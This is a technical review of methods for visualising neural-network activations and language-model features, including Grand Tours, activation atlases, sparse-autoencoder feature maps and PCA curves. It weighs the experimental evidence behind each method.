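A hidden layer of 512 units would need 512 handles, few of which would have a clear meaning. Using the class directions instead gives ten named handles at any layer, one for each class.

Hoyt and Owen used pairs of class directions as stops on a guided tour, in which the program moves smoothly between chosen views. Their "mechanical" tour of the CIFAR-10 network went from plane and truck to car and truck, then car and ship, then plane and ship. At layer 30, truck images tended to have positive values along the car direction. By layer 46 their values were negative, so the layers in between had pushed two easily confused classes apart.

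They also ran a tour of random views in the same ten-direction space. It showed ten comet-shaped groups pointing away from a common centre, but they found it difficult to see how the groups were related. In their own judgement, the planned tours were much easier to interpret. The planned directions come from the class labels, so these tours favour differences between classes that the researcher already has in mind. This weakens the main attraction of the Grand Tour, which was that it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

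### How much a viewer can take in

The Grand Tour shows every view only in theory. A flat view of ten dimensions has 16 degrees of freedom, and just five settings for each would give about 150 billion views. Many of them look alike, but a viewer still sees only a small sample, one at a time, and has to remember the earlier ones. A flat view of 512 dimensions has 1,020 degrees of freedom.

Shadows of high-dimensional data also pile up in the middle. Laa, Cook and Lee (2020), in *Burning sage*, give a formula for points that evenly fill a ball of radius R in p dimensions. The share that lands within a distance r of the centre of the picture is

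1 − [1 − (r/R)²]^(p/2)

For the central fifth of the radius, this gives 6% of the points in three dimensions, 18% in ten and 87% in a hundred. Laa and colleagues counter this crowding by stretching the middle of the picture. The result is no longer a linear projection, but each dot's position still depends only on its own vector, so the method keeps its main advantage over t-SNE.

Most people who use tours reduce the data first. Laa and colleagues reduced 784-pixel sketches to five principal components, which held about 20% of the variance. The tour showed those components accurately from all sides, but it left out the other 80% or so of the variance.

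Li and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They recommend t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters, since non-linear methods make better use of two dimensions. Their alignment method assumes that each layer takes its input only from the one before, which is not true of many modern networks. It was also computationally demanding on wide convolutional layers, although a faster calculation exists. They suggest using a non-linear method to reduce a layer to a handful of dimensions and touring those. Li and Scheidegger later built a tool for larger networks, which they describe in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021). Combining the two methods makes large layers manageable, but the tour can show only the structure that the non-linear step preserved.

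Newer software is designed to reduce how much the user has to remember. *dtour* (2026) surrounds the main plot with small previews of selected views and lets the user move between them in either direction with a slider. One of its examples moves through a series of maps of Fashion-MNIST, from strong attraction to strong repulsion. A tight cluster of 96 dots among the shirts and dresses spreads out when the user slides back, and the paper calls it an artefact. The method did create the tightness, but the dots have something real in common, since all 96 pictures show short trousers.

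### Tests with users

Li and colleagues report no test with users. They judged the digit event easy to see on their own display, but they already knew when it happened. They also note that researchers disagree about whether animation works better than a row of still pictures.

Tests of tours are rare in general. Spyrison, Cook and Marriott (2023), in *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance*, recruited 108 people with university degrees but little experience of such plots. The participants looked at simulated clusters in four or six dimensions and had to say which variables separated two of them. Each person used three displays:

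- **PCA.** The user chose which two of the first four components to plot.
- **Grand Tour.** The user watched a 15-second animation, up to four times, without being able to steer it.
- **Radial tour.** The user picked a variable, and the program rotated it fully into the view, out of it and back again.

In the simplest condition, the radial tour raised the accuracy score by 0.14 over PCA, from a baseline of about 0.10. The Grand Tour raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. When the separation came from two variables in unequal amounts, the radial tour's advantage shrank to about 0.02. Participants also preferred the radial tour. These results are some evidence that steering helps, but much weaker evidence that watching a rotation helps.

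An experiment at Monash University, *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, compared tours with t-SNE and UMAP more directly. It asked 127 people whether a still map and a tour showed the same four-dimensional data, which they did in every trial analysed. The further apart the clusters were, the more often people recognised the match with UMAP and the less often with t-SNE, which in one example had split a cluster in two. So t-SNE and a tour can leave people with different ideas of the same data. Neither experiment shows that people understand tours of real networks, because both used simulated data with at most six dimensions, fewer than the ten outputs of the digit classifier.

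## The activation atlas of an image network

On an ordinary t-SNE or UMAP map, a viewer has to point at the dots one by one to find out what the inputs in a region have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the dots with artificial images, each standing for all the activation vectors in one small area of the map. They used the resulting atlas to guess what mistakes a classifier would make, then tested the guesses by pasting objects into photographs.

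### How the atlas is made

The classifier was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won a well-known image-classification contest in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Carter and colleagues made an atlas of one layer in five steps:

1. They ran a million training photographs through the network. Because the network is convolutional, the layer gives hundreds of activation vectors per photograph, one for each patch. They kept one at random, avoiding the edges.
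2. They used UMAP to give each of the million vectors a position on a flat map.
3. They divided the map into a grid.
4. In each cell, they averaged the original vectors, which may have 512 numbers each.
5. They synthesised an image for each average and put it in the cell.

In the last step, feature visualisation, the program starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the network responds strongly in a chosen way. In the atlas, that response is the cell's average vector, so the finished image shows roughly what would produce that vector.

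To score an image, the program multiplies each number in its activation vector by the matching number in the target and adds up the products. This sum alone would favour large activations, even those pointing partly in the wrong direction. If the target is (1, 0), an image with activations (3, 4) scores 3, while one with activations (2, 0) scores only 2, although it points in exactly the right direction. Carter and colleagues therefore also multiplied the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the target. With a power of 1, the scores become 1.8 and 2, so the second image ranks higher.

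Each cell also has a label, the class to which its vectors contribute most. Suppose a vector is (2, 0, 3), and raising its numbers by 1, one at a time, would change the "sandbar" score by 0.5, 1 and −0.1. The vector's contribution to "sandbar" is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.7. This number, called the attribution, is accurate for the last layer before the output, where the class scores depend linearly on the vector. For earlier layers it is an approximation, and the labels can be rather chaotic.

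In a middle layer, one side of the atlas runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, beaches and water. Another region shows people, although very few ImageNet classes are specifically about people. Sand and water are separate in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar". A later layer combines them in a single picture. Three separate regions of a middle layer, showing windows, cranes and water, support the class "fireboat".

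### A baseball on a grey whale

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues drew a version of the atlas that placed each picture horizontally by how much more it supported one class than the other, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one picture resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Its strongest attributions in the last layer included "baseball". The researchers guessed that the network used the same detector for both, so a baseball might make it mistake a whale for a shark.

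When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". In another comparison, a shiny metallic picture on the scuba-diver side had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The researchers guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

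A few striking examples could be luck, so the researchers also tested ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph, although allowing several attempts would raise any success rate. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch didn't work just by covering up evidence for the correct class.

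The evidence that baseballs can cause this mistake comes almost entirely from the altered photographs. Before that test, the claim rested on a person's interpretation of one artificial image, picked from many. The test changed a real photograph and recorded the network's classification, which could easily have stayed the same. Another guess, that noodles would make the network mistake a frying pan for a wok, proved weaker. Dimensionality reduction contributed little even to the original clue, because the attributions determined the horizontal position.

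The test is weaker evidence about the cause, since a baseball might raise the shark score through units other than those that respond to teeth. A researcher would have to switch off the shared detector to check, as with unit 460 in the house-number network. Testing patches people chose without the atlas would also help, since the noise patch doesn't show how much the atlas improved the guesses.

Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they note that many comparisons and pictures yield no effective patch. They expect that a different approach would find patches more systematically, and say that adversarial patches, an existing kind of attack, work much more reliably. The atlas's contribution was the idea of looking for this kind of mistake.

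### What a cell can hide

Averaging can create a vector that no photograph produced. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and the other half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2). A picture made from this average may blend two things that never occurred together, or look like neither. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong cell size can hide important features, and some of their atlases switch to a finer grid as the user zooms in. Showing a few of the real image patches behind each cell would show the variety within it.

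UMAP's errors also affect the cells. Vectors that are far apart in the layer can share a cell, while close ones can end up in different regions. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with k-means and other clustering methods instead, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. That judgement was subjective, and a picture that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily represent the layer more accurately. They also traced paths across the atlas, such as from a single person to a crowd, but warned that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in the layer.

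DinoVision, a newer tool released with *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), uses UMAP to map 32,000 concepts extracted from DINOv2, an image network. Users can click on a point to see what activates the concept, but the paper includes a similar warning to interpret the large-scale clusters with caution.

### Are the pictures reliable?

An artificial image can also mislead when the vector behind it is sound. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that feature visualisation can be fooled deliberately. They added units to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and sent the two along different routes. They could then make the visualisations for the last layer show any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

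Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network, which matters more because few people would sabotage a network in this way. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared its activations with those of real photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were little closer to those for a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend it for exploring but not for confirming.

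The baseball experiment follows that advice, because the final test used photographs. The result may also be less severe for atlases, because Geirhos and colleagues made images that maximised single units in the last layer, whereas atlas images are made to match averages of vectors from real photographs. Their check would be easy to repeat on an atlas by feeding its pictures back into the network.

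*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants, on how much such pictures help people. Each participant saw reference images for part of a layer in InceptionV1 and had to say which of two photographs would activate that part strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

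| Reference images | Synthetic | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, one image only | 65% | 73% |

The second row is closer to an atlas, which shows one picture per cell. The synthetic images helped participants, but ordinary photographs helped more, and participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs. The test used the photographs that produced the most extreme activations, so people would probably do worse on typical ones.

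*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* later tested how well people understand what causes a unit to respond. People scored 67% with synthetic images, only slightly better than with no reference images and not significantly better than with photographs or even blurred images.

Experts can also disagree about what an atlas shows. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for a network that classifies microscope images of tissue, and asked four pathologists to name what the pictures showed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers, 0.58 for nine types of tissue and only 0.11 for cancer subclasses. The subclasses are also hard to distinguish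 in real tissue, so the low agreement isn't due only to the atlases. Gustav and colleagues point out that even high agreement would show only that the pictures were recognisable, not that the pathologists understood the network.

### UMAP Tour and the problem of comparing maps

Activation atlases are hard to compare with one another. The same feature can appear in unrelated places on the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different networks. UMAP Tour, a tool that Li and Scheidegger built for larger networks, deals with this by rotating one layout to match the other.

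The tool uses UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions and displays them with the Grand Tour. In one GoogLeNet layer, UMAP's error kept falling until about eight dimensions, well beyond the two of a flat map. To align two layouts, X and Y, of the same images, it finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²

which is the sum of squared distances between each image's two positions. This is called an orthogonal Procrustes problem, and linear algebra gives the answer directly. Because it only rotates, the alignment cannot create or remove clusters.

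Li and Scheidegger also calculate a similarity score, which is 1 for two layouts that differ only by rotation or overall size. A two-dimensional cloud spread equally in both directions scores 0.89 against a copy stretched to three times its width in one direction. A middle layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50, another image classifier, scored 0.810. Both had regions for dogs, food and vehicles, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet that was more spread out in ResNet-50.

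That difference needs checking because the tool aligns UMAP layouts rather than activation vectors, and UMAP may have pulled the group together in only one network. For four small networks, the scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with an established measure calculated from the full activation vectors. This supports using the score to compare whole layers, but provides little evidence about any particular cluster.

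The tool also gave clues about how GoogLeNet handles photographs that contain people. Photographs of dogs with people started near other photographs of people and moved towards those of dogs over several layers. Photographs of fish held by people stayed in their own cluster until the second-to-last layer. Altering the photographs would be a good test here too, for instance removing the person to see whether the fish joined the other fish earlier. Li and Scheidegger present these examples as evidence of what the tool can find, but don't measure whether other users would find the same things.

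### ChannelExplorer and its nine users

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026), in *ChannelExplorer*, did test their tool on users. It is designed to find the layers and channels in which a network fails to keep classes apart. A channel is the grid of activations that one unit produces across all positions in an image, and the tool reduces each channel to a single number for its overall strength. It then offers three views of a layer:

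- **Scatterplot.** By default, t-SNE maps the images. The program also clusters them in the original space and draws outlines around the clusters, so that a viewer can see when the map has separated images that belong together.
- **Similarity matrix.** For each pair of images, the program takes the most active channels and divides the number they share by the number active in either. In one example, 193 shared channels out of 1,364 give a similarity of 0.14.
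- **Heatmap.** Each row is a channel and each column an image, so a channel that responds to only one class appears as a stripe.

The outlines and the matrix are sensible safeguards because neither relies on distances on the map. But the paper states that t-SNE and UMAP preserved global distances between classes while PCA focused more on local structure. This is roughly the reverse of what de Bodt and colleagues measured.

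The participants, described in the paper as expert users, were nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning. Four worked with deep learning, two studied computer science and three came from other fields. Each had a one-hour session, led by one of the paper's authors, with 25 photographs of sharks, cats and dogs. Nobody used another tool for comparison.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues recorded what the participants chose, not how much they liked the tool. They list success rate and time to the first correct hypothesis as measures but give no figures for either, and they say they expected no single correct outcome. They mainly report agreement among the participants. All nine said the two kinds of shark were the easiest classes to confuse. When asked which class varied most within itself, five chose Persian cats and four chose white sharks.

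The participants also had to trace a confusing image back through the network to a layer where the confusion became less noticeable. They all chose layers between the sixth and tenth blocks. The paper calls this a similar range and treats it as evidence of stable reasoning. An earlier version, *ChannelExplorer* (2025), reports the same range, apparently from the same study, but says the answers "widely varied".

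In the last task, the participants picked channels they thought were misleading the network, all from the bottom half of the heatmap. Removing those channels left the network's performance unchanged. But when Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed 74% of the layer's channels in a separate experiment, the accuracy score fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. Almost any selection from the bottom half would therefore have passed the test. If the channels had been misleading the network, removing them should have improved its answers.

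## Maps and curves inside large language models

Researchers now make the same kinds of pictures of large language models, but a dot doesn't always represent an input. In maps that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023, each dot represents a feature, a pattern that a second network found in a language model's activation vectors. Other groups use PCA to look for circles and curves. These pictures have led to claims about how language models work, and researchers have tested some of these claims by changing numbers inside a model and recording its answers.

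### What a feature is

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute an activation vector for each token in every layer. Individual units are often hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

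Their explanation is that the model represents more patterns than it has units. It can do this by giving each pattern its own direction, a particular mixture of many units, as long as few patterns are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the activity of one feature, which can't be negative. Training penalises both the approximation error and the sum of the f values, so most f values are zero for any one token.

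Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could build the vector (3, 3) from 3 of the first direction and 3 of the second, with a total activity of 6, or from 4.24 of the diagonal direction alone. The penalty is lower for the diagonal, which uses one active feature instead of two.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 units. The resulting lists of features, which they called dictionaries, ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features.

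### Neighbours on the feature map

"Towards Monosemanticity" used UMAP to map the feature directions from dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, with one dot for each of the 20,992 features. The paper points out tight clusters for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

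They take the map as confirmation that similar features point in similar directions. But UMAP gives a point's nearest neighbour full weight however far away it is, and among 20,992 random directions in 512 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would typically be about 80 degrees away, making the two almost unrelated. The real evidence is the angles between features, which a researcher can calculate without a map. The layout also depends on which other vectors are on the map, as the test with RoBERTa's news articles showed.

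Bricken and colleagues had better evidence that the base64 features belong together. The three features in the middle dictionary seem to cover the same tokens as the single feature in the smallest one. One responds more to letters and another to digits, but these two predict mostly the same next tokens. The main difference is that the digit feature rarely predicts another digit, probably because the model's vocabulary combines neighbouring digits into one token. The researchers had not expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64, and the third feature puzzled them until they decoded its strongest examples. These contained readable text, unlike the examples for the other two features.

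To compare two features for technical writing, the researchers took the tokens on which one was active, calculated the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on those tokens, and linked the pair if the similarity exceeded about 0.4. This connected broad features in the small dictionary to narrower ones in the larger dictionaries. For example, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose was linked to a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text, which predicted words such as "dataset" and "classifier".

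The timing of a feature's activity is stronger evidence here than the words it predicts. In a model with only one such layer, a feature's effect on the next token is almost a weighted sum of the numbers in its direction, so features with similar directions predict similar words almost automatically.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to a later edition of the paper (2026), they trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and changing a feature's activity could steer the model's behaviour to match the feature's description. Steering provides evidence about what a feature does that its position on a map can't.

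Feature descriptions can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, praises the work but objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. It argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If so, sensible labels can make a neighbourhood of features look tidier than it is.

### Circles of days and months

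A sparse autoencoder assigns one direction to each feature, so it may break up a structure that needs two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such structures in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, a larger model from the French company Mistral.

They grouped features whose directions had a high cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from that group's features alone, ran PCA on the result, and examined pairs of components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral.

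The researchers chose the principal components that showed the circles most clearly, usually the second and third. The first component tracked how strongly the features were active, so the whole structure is closer to a cone. Because PCA sorts components by variance, the second and third together can account for at most two thirds of the total variance. That total covers only the rebuilt vectors, which leave out everything the other features encode.

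To rely less on judging the pictures by eye, Engels and colleagues scored each group on two tests. One measured whether the picture could be split into two independent quantities, as a map can be split into latitude and longitude. The other measured whether many of the points lay close to a single line. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 in GPT-2. These rankings are evidence that the circles are unusual, but not that GPT-2 uses them.

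Its answers suggest that it doesn't use them for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as which day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B, from Meta | 29 | 143 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing.

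### Moving a day round the circle

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether changing a position on the circle changes the answer. They collected activation vectors at the day or month token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe, a set of weights that maps each vector as closely as possible to its place on a perfect circle. For day number α, the target is

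(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

A good fit to a circle would not mean much by itself, because if seven vectors are all equally far apart, some linear projection puts them on a perfect circle in any order. Such vectors span six dimensions, so reducing them to five would still allow a close fit. The circle that appeared in the top two components alone, in many layers, is more convincing because PCA was not given the order of the days.

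In the intervention, the researchers moved the point to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. If the question was "two days from Monday" and they moved the point from Monday's place to Friday's, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a Friday question.

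They repeated the test in Mistral's layer 8 with the plane they had found through the autoencoder. The new answer scored 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 when they used the probe's plane. A lead of 2 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the probe's plane had almost no effect.

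These tests show that the plane carries the information about which day the question mentions, but not that the model adds two days by moving two places round the circle. A plane with the days in a scrambled order might also pass the probe test if it kept all seven apart, so a scrambled probe would have been a useful comparison.

Engels and colleagues also plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday", which lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which lay towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously, but the plot is the only evidence, and it doesn't show whether Mistral uses the positions in between.

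### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Llama-3.1-8B does addition in problems such as "six months after August". The model's representations of days and months form circles, but the paper found that it solves this problem by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

They located the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe for the answer's circle found nothing reliable there until layers 22 to 25, although layer 18 already contained the information needed for the answer. The model did represent the sum with circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits ordinary decimal arithmetic. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of n/T of a full turn:

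| Sum | Month | Angle with period 12 | Angle with period 10 | Angle with period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 60° | 72° | 144° |
| 14 | February | 60° | 144° | 288° |

If Llama added on the circle of months, it would not distinguish 2 from 14. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation vector from a month question into a plain addition question. When the month question was "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. When they copied in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model output February.

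They also traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. However, the researchers had to exaggerate the decimal circles tenfold to steer the answers, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. They also warn that other models may work differently.

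The two sets of results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the month token in early layers, where the circle identifies the month, while Feucht and colleagues studied the later step that combines the month with a number. Llama-3.1-8B does not add by going round the circle, though someone who saw only the circle would naturally guess that it does.

### Why circles appear at all

The circles may come from the text that the models learn from. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts with how often words appear near each other. If the figure for two months depends only on the time between them, January and March have the same relation as June and August. The mathematics then predicts that PCA will arrange the months in waves around the year, with coordinates

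cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12)

for month m and a whole number k. With k = 1, these two coordinates form a circle. The paper reports that real text fits the assumption well.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves similar results for other kinds of symmetry. It uses them to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

These theories are better than a description of a picture because they predict the shape from separate data. They also imply that the shape is weaker evidence of how the model computes. A model can develop a circle just by learning which words occur together, which would explain why GPT-2 has circles for questions it can't answer.

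### Curves from random steps

A linear projection can show a striking curve even when the data are random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied plots of a network's weights during training. Researchers had recorded all the weights after each step, treated each record as a point, and used PCA to plot the path. The paths were smooth curves, and the top two components accounted for most of the variance.

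Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared them with a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two positions is almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. Every such walk has nearly the same shape apart from its orientation and size, and PCA produces the same picture each time.

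After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

Each component is a wave, and plotting one wave against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that swings in two directions at different rates. If the first component is x = cos(πt/n) and the second is y = ½ cos(2πt/n), then y = x² − ½, which is a parabola. A reader might think the path went in one direction and then turned back, although every step was random.

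The share of variance in component k is 6/(π²k²):

| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 90.7% |

The random walk uses every available dimension equally, yet its first two components hold three quarters of its variance, which the paper rounds up to about 80%. Readers can therefore use the percentage next to a PCA map to see how much the map leaves out, but a high percentage is not evidence that the data have a simple structure.

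Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. They then recorded the roughly 25 million weights of the image classifier ResNet-50-v2 during training. In the middle of training, the path of the weights looked very much like the random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. This suggests that the weights drifted steadily in one direction. The evidence for that drift comes from comparing the path with a random walk, since the curve alone would look much the same either way.

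### The curve that tracks line length

The same caution applies to any ordered series of vectors in which neighbours are similar. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a series in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, while studying how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to keep count of the characters in the line and judge whether the next word fits.

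The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activation vectors after the second layer. Then they ran PCA on the 150 averages. The top six components explained 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix.

Under Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula, six components of a long random walk would hold 91% of the variance, and the first three would also form a smooth, bending curve. The shape and the percentage are therefore weak evidence that the model has a special structure for counting. The 95% also describes only the averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between tokens other than the count, so the six components presumably hold much less of the variance among individual activation vectors.

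Much stronger evidence comes from two interventions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activation vectors that lay in the top components (the counting subspace), and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the counting subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. If the subspace had held general information about the text, other predictions should have worsened too.

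The researchers also changed the count directly. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average vector for a different count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Making the change only within the six dimensions was enough to change the prediction.

The geometry also helped the researchers explain the calculation. An attention head, a part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens, rotates the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is best when the count is slightly below the width, so a close match indicates that the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output estimates how many characters remain. Two components accounted for 92% of the variance in that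 estimate, and the researchers confirmed its role with the same two kinds of intervention.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues drew this boundary from averages and used it to predict line breaks in real text. The predictions scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

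The curve has ripples. Activation vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again. This pattern appears in the similarities between the average activation vectors, so the PCA plot did not create it. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced it by projecting an artificial circle of vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, from 150 dimensions to five. They argue that the model also has few dimensions to work with, and that ripples are the best way to keep many counts distinct in them. Their explanation isn't specific to counting, and similar curves for colours, dates and years look like the same solution, but the resemblance doesn't show that a model uses those curves.

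Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using an attribution graph, a diagram that links two features when one is estimated to raise or lower the activity of the other on a particular prompt. A map of feature directions instead shows which features are similar. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without the graph, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The graph led them to ten features that were active at successive ranges of the character count, which suggested a continuous curve.

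*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models that anyone can download, also found features that are most active at particular positions in a line. But the features' automatically written labels often did not mention their role in counting, so a user who searched a feature map by label would probably have overlooked them.

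## The Embedding Projector compared with other tools

Google's Embedding Projector maps any vectors a user loads into it. It runs in a web browser, either on its own or inside TensorBoard, the display tool for Google's TensorFlow software. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) describe the program in *Embedding Projector* but report no experiment with users. Two of them, Viégas and Wattenberg, also wrote the Distill article on t-SNE's errors that year. Other research groups later tested their own tools against the Projector.

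### What a user can do with it

Smilkov and colleagues began by informally interviewing engineers and researchers at Google. The interviewees wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall layout and its clusters, and find meaningful directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman" in word embeddings.

The user loads a text file of vectors or a saved TensorFlow model and chooses a type of map, in two or three dimensions. For PCA, the program calculates ten components and the user picks which to plot. t-SNE runs in the browser while the user watches, and later versions also offer UMAP. The user can rotate and zoom, colour the dots by label, search for a word, and save a view for colleagues. The user can also select some of the points and run PCA or t-SNE on those alone, which often shows more than zooming in because the new map is fitted only to those points.

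The third kind of map has custom axes. The user types two search terms, and the program averages the vectors that match each one and draws an axis from one average to the other. Suppose email phrases ending in a full stop average (1, 4, 2) and those ending in an exclamation mark average (4, 0, 2). The difference is (3, −4, 0), which scales to (0.6, −0.8, 0) at length 1. The averages sit at −2.6 and 2.4 on the axis, and a phrase with the vector (2, 1, 5) sits at 0.4, slightly nearer the exclamation marks. With real email phrases, this view showed a surprisingly regular relationship between the two kinds of ending.

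Custom axes are linear projections, so they are easier to interpret than t-SNE, but they can mislead when the groups are small. Two groups of 10 random points each in 500 dimensions would typically appear about 10 standard deviations apart on an axis drawn between their averages. With 10,000 points in each group, the gap would be about 0.3 standard deviations. A user with small groups can check for this by building the axis from some of the points and seeing whether it also separates the others.

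### Checking a dot against its real neighbours

When the user clicks on a dot, the Projector lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them on the map. It calculates the list from the original vectors, so the map's errors don't affect it. If a listed neighbour is far from the selected dot on the map, the map has separated two similar inputs. If the dot right next to the selected one is missing from a long list, the map has probably put two different inputs together.

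Users could also use the distances to detect an impostor dataset like those of Bergam and colleagues, which they cannot do from the map or the order of the neighbours. If the impostor's squared distances all lay between 1 and 1.01, every distance in the list would be between 1.000 and 1.005, and a user who scrolled down would see that the "nearest" neighbours are hardly nearer than the other points.

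The list corrects the map for one point at a time, and a user with 10,000 dots will probably click on the few that already look interesting. *Emblaze* (2022) describes a tool that makes checking quicker by drawing lines from the dot under the pointer to its nearest neighbours in the original space. As the user moves the pointer across the map, long lines reveal regions where the map has placed neighbours far apart. The tool's designers had interviewed machine-learning practitioners, many of whom avoided tools based on dimensionality reduction because they feared drawing wrong conclusions.

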